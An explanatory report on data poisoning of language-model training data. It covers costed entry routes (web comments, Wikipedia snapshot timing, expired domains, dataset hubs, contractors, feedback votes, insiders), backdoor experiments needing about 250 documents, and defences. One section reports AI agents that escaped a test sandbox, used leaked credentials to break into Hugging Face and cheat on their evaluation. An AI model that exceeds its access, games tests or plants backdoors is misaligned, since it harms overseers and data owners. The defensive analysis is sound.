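# Data poisoning as a deliberate attack on AI training, and its possible use as economic sabotage

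## What data poisoning is and how training exposes a model to it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model's training data. An attacker adds, alters or removes data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model or the computers that train it. Researchers showed early versions of the attack on spam filters in 2004. Interest has since moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because their developers take most of the training text from the public web, where a great many people can publish.

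### How developers build a model

Few developers publish every step of training a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, does, so its Olmo 3 models are a convenient example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a model) and release the data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Both models are small compared with the leading commercial ones. The proportions may well differ at the large companies, but as far as outsiders can tell, the order of the stages is much the same.

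Building a model begins with a training corpus, the whole collection of text on which the model will train. Crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they reach, have copied a large part of the web, and anyone can download the copies from an archive named Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus, and 100% for two other open corpora. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

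Much of a saved web page is menus and boilerplate, so software first extracts the plain text. Filters then discard most of that text. In the Dolma 3 pipeline, simple rules drop documents that are too short, too repetitive or on a blocklist. A language classifier then keeps only pages it scores as more than 65% likely to be English, and a quality classifier scores the rest so that pages below a threshold can be removed. When Graf and colleagues inserted simulated comments into saved pages and ran the pages through these filters, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, leaving about one page in eighteen. Pages with their original comments did little better. The filters select for readable English prose, but they do not check whether a statement is true or who wrote it.

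Pretraining comes next. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Ettinger and colleagues began with a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 30,000 years to read that much. Two shorter stages follow. The first, called "midtraining", uses 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The second uses another 50 to 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents.

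A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into one, and in Olmo 3 this takes three steps:

- Examples. The model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests.
- Preferences. The model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse.
- Rewards. The model attempts problems, such as those in mathematics or code, and software rewards the answers that pass a check.

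Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and a chatbot. Other models wrote much of the rest. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million processor-hours to generate synthetic data, largely for post-training.

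Who can attack depends on the stage of training. An outsider can reach pretraining by putting text on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access to a later part of the pipeline, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out. That access may not be hard to get. Organisations often collect their example answers from crowdworkers and open-source volunteers, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says these contributions are difficult to vet. Attackers can also gain access through outside contractors, though researchers have done less work on how practical that is.

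### What an attacker may want

Most poisoning has one of three aims. One is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a bank might use a model that catches every forged payslip except those with a certain faint mark. The bank's routine tests would show nothing wrong, because nobody at the bank would know to include the mark. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives this reason for why standard evaluations can miss a backdoor.

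An attacker may instead plant a falsehood or a bias, which needs no trigger and appears whenever somebody raises the subject. For example, a shopper who asks which of two cars is more reliable might get the answer that one manufacturer arranged. Graf and colleagues experimented with this kind of rivalry, using training text that favoured one company in each of three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna.

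In general degradation, the attacker wants the model to get worse at everything, rather than only when it meets a particular trigger or subject. A translation program, for example, might start to make more mistakes in every letter it translates. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this availability poisoning, because it deprives people of a working system, and notes that developers can usually detect it by watching ordinary measures of accuracy. A successful attack therefore tends to be noticed, which is a problem for a saboteur who hopes to stay hidden.

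The literature does not clearly separate these aims. Graf and colleagues, for instance, class it as degradation of a model's quality when the model responds with nonsense to certain phrases. By the definitions above, that is a backdoor, because it has a trigger and the model works normally for everyone who does not use it. The distinction matters because experimenters have planted backdoors with as few as 250 poisoned documents. A reader who classes such a backdoor as degradation may conclude that 250 documents can spoil a whole model, which the result does not support.

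Data poisoning also includes removing data, though hardly anyone has tested this. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all published attacks insert or substitute text, and identified deletion as a gap in the research.

### Attacks that resemble data poisoning

Suppose an AI assistant falsely warns a customer that a certain make of car has dangerous brakes. If someone planted that claim in the training data, this is data poisoning. The falsehood is stored in the model's weights, so the assistant can repeat it without an internet connection.

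But many assistants also use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a customer asks a question and base the answer on what they find. A false web page can then produce the same warning although the model never trained on it. The warning stops once someone takes the page down or stops the search tool from returning it. A developer must repair the model to remove a falsehood from its weights, and Graf and colleagues note that repair after poisoned pretraining may mean training again from scratch.

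Prompt injection hides an instruction in the material a language model is given to work on. The model receives that material and its user's instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in an e-mail or a web page can act as a command, for example to disparage the car. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a command on the database behind it. The injected instruction affects the model because it is part of the current input. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may carry the instruction into later ones, and some researchers call this "poisoning" the agent's memory, but it involves no training and doesn't depend on a corrupted training corpus.

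Last, someone may have tampered with the model directly, by altering its weights or training procedure, and then offered the result for others to download. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "poisoning" for both this and attacks on data, although the techniques and consequences differ a good deal. An attacker who runs the training has advantages over one who can only leave text on the web, so a high success rate in an experiment where the attacker controls training is little evidence of the danger from web text. Screening the corpus also will not protect a firm that downloads a model somebody has already altered.

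To tell these cases apart, an analyst can first ask the question again in a fresh session with search switched off. If the warning disappears, it probably came from retrieval or prompt injection. If it persists, the analyst can compare the weights with the developer's own copy to rule out tampering after release. If the weights match, the model probably acquired the claim during training. There may still be no attacker, because the web contains many honest mistakes and models also produce false claims that were not in their training data. To show that it was poisoning, the analyst needs to find the planted text or some trace of the person who planted it. One case can also become another, since a page that somebody puts up today to mislead a search tool may enter the next crawl and become training data.

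### From spam filters to image backdoors

The early victims were spam filters of the kind that learn from a user's own mail. Such a filter estimates, for each word, how likely a message containing it is to be spam:

P(spam | word) = P(word | spam) × P(spam) ÷ [P(word | spam) × P(spam) + P(word | legitimate) × P(legitimate)]

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that "meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. The formula gives a message containing "meeting" about a 5% chance of being spam, so the word is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If spammers add "meeting" to their messages until it occurs in 30% of spam, and the filter trains on that mail, the figure rises to 60%. The word then counts against any message that contains it, including an invitation from a colleague.

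Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried this on a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. They added 100 words to the body of each spam message, drawn at random from the thousand most common words in English. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 0.85 to 0.67, and from 0.94 to 0.84 in a version of the filter that ignored uninformative words. The filter still caught all the spam, but it also marked more legitimate mail as spam. Stern and colleagues doubted that anyone would do this in practice, since all the big spammers would have to cooperate and any who didn't would get more of their own mail delivered.

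John Graham-Cumming, the author of a popular filter, had presented attacks of his own at a conference at MIT that year, but those mainly slipped messages past a filter and did not corrupt what it learned. In a review of the evidence two years later, Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reported a new test in which he flooded a filter with one-word messages to dilute its statistics. It took 341,700 of them to get 101 spam messages through, out of 3,417. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". (Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. The experiment by Stern and colleagues fits their definition and is older.)

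In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the widely used SpamBayes filter useless with 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or about 1%. But each attack message contained a whole dictionary. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the genuine mail. A poisoning rate can be small by one measure and enormous by another, so a reported percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts.

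*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) examined attacks on classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes of data. Attacks of this kind search for the training point that will do the most harm. The attacker retrains the classifier with a candidate point included, measures the error, moves the point to increase the error, and repeats. The paper's analysis assumed that the attacker knew the victim's training data, which is seldom realistic, so it describes a worst case.

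Gu and colleagues introduced image backdoors in 2017 with BadNets. They added a small patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign, to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the wrong label but still read ordinary signs correctly, which made the attack harder to notice than the spam attacks.

### What the open web changed

Earlier attackers had to reach a particular victim, either by emailing a mailbox whose filter learned from incoming mail or by gaining access to a labelled set of images. When developers scrape the web for training data, attackers can publish a text and wait for crawlers to collect it, without knowing which companies will use it. However, this gives them less control. Graf and colleagues describe their influence as indirect and probabilistic, since attackers do not choose which pages the crawlers save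 or which ones the filters keep.

Poisoned models have also become harder to repair. Spam filters are retrained often, perhaps every week, so Graham-Cumming could recommend regular retraining as a defence. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including 47 days for pretraining and its two follow-on stages. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The harm can also spread beyond the one person or office that a poisoned spam filter affected, because other firms build their own products on a general-purpose model and may inherit its faults.

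### Sabotage

Sabotage is covert or open damage to a rival's capacity, which in AI means its data, its models or its compute (the chips, data centres and power that train and run models). Economic sabotage aims to make a rival firm or country lose money, customers or time. Early work on data poisoning already considered this motive. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who poisons a client's spam filter so that it blocks competitors' bids, and in their tests a well-informed attacker could keep the chosen message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

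Data poisoning and sabotage overlap only in part. A marketer who seeds the web with praise for his own product may be poisoning training data, but he wants people to keep using the model so that they see his advertising. Cutting the power to a data centre is sabotage but does not involve poisoning. Some strategists have proposed that states use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

Someone protecting a training set starts with the data and has to work out who could have written it, how much poisoned data would do harm, and what screening and testing would catch. An analyst judging a claim of sabotage starts with a model that gives false answers or fails, and has to establish whether training caused the problem, whether anyone intended it, and how much the victim lost.

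## Finding out who could alter the training data

To judge how dangerous a poisoned document would be, a defender first needs to know who could get one into the corpus. For years researchers mostly skipped this question. Hundreds of papers assumed that the attacker could already change the training set, and studied what the changes would do. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could have altered part of each of ten popular datasets. They did not poison any data, but they worked out what an attack would cost, bought some of the web addresses involved and warned the people who maintained the datasets.

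### Web crawls

The simplest way to get text into a web crawl is to put up a website, which costs a few dollars a year. The Pravda network does this on a large scale with pro-Kremlin articles. But crawlers may miss a new site, and a suspicious developer can block the whole domain. An attacker can reduce both problems by writing on other people's pages, such as in the comments under a news article or a recipe.

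Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first figure, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they added simulated comments averaging 37.5 words to the saved pages and ran the Olmo 3 developers' extraction software on them. The third is the pass rate of the Dolma 3 filters. An attempt on a randomly chosen page would therefore have about a 0.13% chance of success. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) To get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that planted a backdoor in earlier experiments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues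 think automated commenting software could do that.

The 0.13% is an average over all pages in the crawl, most of which have no comments. For pages that do, the other two factors give a chance of about 4%, so an attacker who targeted only those pages would need only about 6,000 attempts. However, the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, whereas many sites require a login, hold comments for approval or block spam. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common platform, with the default settings, because posting on live sites might have harmed the people who use them. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to comment on every available page in the crawl to reach that share.

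The estimate also rests on a single open pipeline, and commercial companies' crawlers and filters may let through more or less. A comment that reaches the corpus may not change the model, either. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text in which planted comments made up 0.1% of the tokens. The largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary instruction tuning on clean data shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Short comments on long pages also make up a far smaller share of the corpus's tokens than the share of documents they appear in, so even a successful campaign might not reach 0.1%. At a rate of 0.001%, the comments still shifted the untuned model's preference by 11 points, but the shift was only 2.3 points after tuning.

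Advertisers also put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that advertisements are not a practical way to poison training data. Browsers load ads after the page itself, and Common Crawl saves the page before the ads load.

Developers can close this route by stripping comments when they extract the text, or by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Most filters score whole pages, so a planted comment may get through if the article above it is good.

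### Wikipedia snapshots

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site, so they train on snapshots, complete copies that Wikipedia made twice a month when Carlini and colleagues studied it. If an article contains a false sentence when the snapshot software copies it, that sentence stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live article five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack "frontrunning" because the attacker edits the article just before it is copied.

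The attack depends on timing. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within half an hour when it would reach a given one, though they allowed for an error of an hour to be cautious. In 18 months of editing records, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia. They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English. The smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

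The 6.5% is a share of articles, not of words. An attacker is unlikely to reach it, because the estimate doesn't account for the bans and limits that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who vandalised hundreds of thousands of articles. But the estimate also assumes one attempt per article, so an attacker who targeted only a few articles and kept trying might do better.

How much this matters depends on the corpus. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but it makes up only a tiny part of Dolma 3. An attacker who altered the full 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. Even so, 6.5% of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles is more than 400,000.

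Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that volunteers revert 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the procedure may not have changed. A defender can get much the same protection without Wikipedia's help by taking a snapshot that is a few weeks old and applying the later reversions to it.

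### Expired domains in published link lists

Some datasets are lists of links. LAION-400M, for instance, covers about 400 million images, but its publisher distributes only their web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original sites. Publishers distribute links because storing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems.

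The weakness is that the images can change between listing and download. Suppose the list includes 500 photographs from a gardening website, and the owner later stops paying for the domain. Anyone can then buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The list and its captions stay the same, but everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new owner's pictures. Carlini and colleagues call this "split-view" poisoning, because the person who made the list and the person who trains on it see different things.

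At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Older lists are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but even a new list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M, a similar dataset, took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. Poisoning far fewer images may be enough. In a simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, without changing the captions, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

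To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, they bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In the one dataset whose original images they had, they found one case, in which the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M either.

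The main fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the original. After the warning, six datasets began to publish hashes of their images: LAION-400M, the three parts of the larger LAION-5B, and Google's CC3M and CC12M. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. But the check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a strict check would have discarded more than half of the images still available. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

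### Code repositories

Anyone can open a free account on a code-hosting site and publish a repository. AI developers use public code in pretraining, and often again in midtraining. Changing a well-known project is harder, because an attacker must get its maintainers to accept the change, steal a maintainer's password, or become a maintainer. The extra work may be worthwhile, since AI developers are more likely to select a well-known project and less likely to examine it.

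Attackers can put poison in the text that accompanies code as well as in the code itself. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers wrote some of their poisoned documents as changelogs, manual pages and commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to their changes. Public repositories contain a lot of such text. The researchers put the documents directly into the training corpus, so the experiment does not show how many of them a code filter would have removed.

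A developer can reduce the risk by training on fixed versions of projects with a long public history and by holding back recent changes until maintainers have had a chance to notice a bad one.

### Dataset hubs and the break-in at Hugging Face

A dataset hub is a site where people share data for others to train on. The best known is Hugging Face, which hosted more than 100,000 public datasets when Fendley and colleagues wrote their review. Anyone can upload a dataset, and the owner can change it after other people start relying on it. A poisoned dataset can reach any stage of training, but post-training is probably the most exposed, because small ready-made sets of examples are convenient. An attacker can alter somebody else's dataset by stealing the owner's credentials or breaking into the hub.

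In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping a test environment in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials left in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the site and shared the credentials with other agents. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also modified one of its private source-code repositories, though the change never reached production. They got in using a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers run hidden code when they processed it. It is therefore safer to process downloaded data on an isolated machine.

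The agents could almost certainly have altered some of the datasets on the hub, since anyone with an owner's credentials can change that owner's data, and the change looks like any other update. It is harder to know whether the break-in also let them alter everyone else's data, because a server that can read a dataset may not have permission to overwrite it.

The official statements only partly establish whether they did alter any data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, a weaker claim than the "verified clean" it used for the company's software. The disclosure does not explain how Hugging Face checked the datasets or whether it compared them with earlier copies. Hugging Face published it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI contacted the company about the credentials OpenAI had found in the agents' files.

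Hugging Face later released a more detailed timeline. According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped and no writes to its databases from the machines it examined. The post rightly calls these "bounded findings", because they don't cover machines that nobody examined and may not cover edits made with an owner's credentials.

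OpenAI describes agents writing to public dataset repositories, but the agents used these to pass commands and store stolen files. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, also carried out an outside review, but it was not an audit of Hugging Face's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, and that they concentrated on how the agents worked together.

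The agents probably did not poison anything. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that they broke in to cheat on their test, and an agent looking for answers has little reason to corrupt other people's data. The 14 credentials are more worrying because they were in a public dataset, where someone who did want to poison a model might have found them. A defender who relies on a dataset from the hub can compare the current version with a copy saved before the incident, and train only on a fixed version whose hash they have recorded.

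### Contractors

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* assumes that post-training data is "usually privately curated and safe". That's a reasonable simplification for an experiment about pretraining, but a defender shouldn't rely on it, since members of the public supplied some of Olmo 3's post-training examples through WildChat.

Many companies also pay people to write examples or to choose the better of two answers. An attacker can take such a job or bribe someone who already has one, which may require only a few weeks of work or a modest sum. Each worker also supplies a far larger share of the data than a web commenter could expect to supply of a pretraining corpus. Someone who supplied 1,000 preference pairs to a set the size of Olmo 3's, for example, would control 0.7% of it.

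The usual control is to give some tasks to several workers who don't know each other and look for any who often disagree with the rest. This works less well for long written answers, where honest people differ too. The developer should also record who wrote each item, so that it can remove everything written by a worker it no longer trusts. If a supplier hires the workers, the contract has to require these records, or the developer may receive the finished data without them.

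### User feedback

Many chatbots let people mark an answer as good or bad, and some developers use these votes in preference training. Voting requires only an account. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could use these votes to change a model's behaviour for everyone.

The attack works because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a user wants a chatbot to claim that a healthy company is about to go bankrupt. He writes a prompt that sometimes produces the claim, and votes for the answers that contain it. When the developer trains on those votes, the model becomes more likely to make the claim to people who have never seen his prompt. Hillel and colleagues used this method to plant invented facts in a model, make it more likely to write insecure code, and teach it plausible but false financial news, which someone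 might use to try to move a share price.

Hillel and colleagues found that preference training can change what a model treats as fact, as well as matters of style such as how polite or long its answers are. How much one person could change a large commercial chatbot this way depends on what the company does with the votes. A company that never trains on public votes is not exposed to this attack. One that does can limit how much any single account counts and hold back new factual claims that only a handful of accounts have voted for, though an attacker with many accounts could weaken both protections.

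### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train on text written by other models, in pretraining as well as post-training. Outsiders usually cannot edit this text, but they may be able to influence it. If a developer has a model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose, a false claim on one of those pages may remain in the rewritten text. Graf and colleagues tested this with several kinds of poison. Rewriting removed the more artificial strings, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense, but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims. Because rewriting also changes the wording, a defender who later searches the corpus for the original sentence may not find it.

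The model that writes the data is another possible source. If it has a bias or a backdoor, its output may pass some of that on. A developer who uses another company's model usually knows little about how that company trained it. The developer should record which model wrote each item and which source document the model used. Then, if either turns out to be bad, the developer can find and remove everything that came from it.

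### Insiders

Carlini and colleagues assumed that the people who maintain, collect and download datasets are honest. Their prices therefore don't apply to insiders, who don't need to buy domains or get past filters. An employee with the right permissions can change the corpus after all screening, at any stage of training. Insiders are also well placed to delete documents, which is hard for most outsiders. An insider might also tamper with the training code, but that is sabotage of the training process rather than data poisoning.

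An outsider with stolen credentials can do much the same. During the July incident, an agent exploited a flaw in the internal store that supplied software to OpenAI's test machines, making the trusted name of one file point to the agent's own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. The file contained software rather than training data, but link lists have a similar weakness, because the contents can change while the name stays the same. A company can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve changes to the corpus, keeping a log that ordinary staff cannot edit, and checking the stored data against its hashes just before training starts.

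### A table for the defender's own corpus

A defender can collect the answers in a table like the one below. The last two columns are blank because only the defender can fill them in. Ideally, the table should give the share of data in tokens as well as documents. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model will often have to write "unknown" for the pretraining sources, and should not treat that as "none".

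| Point of entry | Who can write there | Cost to an attacker | Stage it reaches | Main control | Share of our data | Control in place, and date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Anyone with a website, or a comment box on someone else's | A few dollars a year for a site; about 190,000 random attempts for 250 documents through comments | Pretraining | Strip comments; give less weight to pages where anyone can post | | |
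| Wikipedia snapshots | Anyone who can edit an article | Free, but needs good timing | Pretraining | Use an older snapshot and apply later reversions | | |
| Expired domains in link lists | Anyone who buys the domain | $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2023 | Mostly the pretraining of image models | Check hashes at download | | |
| Code repositories | Anyone, in their own repository; maintainers, in established ones | Free for a new repository; much effort for a well-known one | Pretraining and midtraining | Fix versions; delay recent changes | | |
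| Dataset hubs | The dataset's owner, or anyone with the owner's credentials | Free to upload; stolen credentials to alter another's data | Any stage, especially post-training | Fix the version and record its hash | | |
| Contractors | Hired writers and raters, and their employers | A few weeks of work, or a bribe | Post-training | Overlapping tasks; a record of who wrote each item | | |
| User feedback | Anyone with an account | Free | Post-training | Limit the weight of each account, or do not train on public votes | | |
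| Text written by other models | Whoever influenced the source documents or the model | Depends on the source | Any stage | Record the model and source document for each item | | |
| Insiders | Staff with write access, or anyone who steals it | A bribe, a job or a break-in | Any stage | Second approval; protected logs; a final hash check | | |

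## Estimating how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Until late 2025, researchers usually measured the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and poisoned 0.1% of the training text. They tried three backdoors, which made a model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may be confidential) or comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and made the model favour a certain product or a false claim. Every attack except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect after post-training, and the gibberish backdoor did so even with only 0.001% of the text poisoned.

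At the time, 0.1% seemed within an attacker's reach. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus that Zhang and colleagues drew on, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker could poison 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone. In Dolma 3, as noted earlier, the same attack would reach only about 0.004%.

If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, the attack gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb (Chinchilla scaling) is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in later experiments. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same share would be almost nine million documents.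 The volume of clean text therefore seemed to protect the largest models.

But the 2024 experiment could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so lowering the share also lowered the number by the same factor. Separating the two required changing the size of the corpus while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

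### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus size. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

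The backdoor was the gibberish one. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)]

N is the number of tokens in the continuation, and p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as random draws from 50 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for readable prose and very high for gibberish. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because they judged that the text had noticeably broken down at that point.

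The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the standard 600-million-parameter model, but this made no clear difference. The models also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, and they matched most closely in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

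Of the three numbers of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues tried, 250 was the smallest that worked. That was about 420,000 tokens, and they failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens. The real threshold for this backdoor is probably between 100 and 250 documents, and it may differ a little from one model to another. The older results fit this reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues used about a million poisoned tokens at a share of 0.001%, and about 100,000 at 0.0001%, where they saw no clear effect.

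### The arithmetic

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

The table compares this with what an attacker would need under the older assumption of a fixed 0.1%.

| Corpus | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
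| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Olmo 3 (extrapolation) | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% | 3.5 million |
| A corpus of 15 trillion tokens (extrapolation) | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

The corpus in the last row is 58 times the size of the largest one in the experiment, and the attacker controls about one token in 36 million. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale.

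### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed pretraining from published checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

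They also tested whether long training on clean text protects a model. They took Pythia checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (a batch is the group of examples behind one adjustment of the weights) and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. Four such batches were enough to implant the backdoor in every case, although the last checkpoint had trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250.

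The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed hardly changed as the number of clean examples varied from 1,000 to 100,000. They got comparable results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. On that model, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

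"Near-constant" allows for some growth. Souly and colleagues had software search for a simple formula that matched the GPT-3.5 results, and it found:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β gives:

β = log[ln(n/2) ÷ ln(1/attack success rate)] ÷ log(1/0.9)

The number of poisoned examples therefore grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. For an 80% success rate, β rises from about 32 to about 37 as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The actual runs needed 50 to 90, so those values are too low, perhaps because the published constants are rounded. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so this one only indicates how slowly the requirement might grow.

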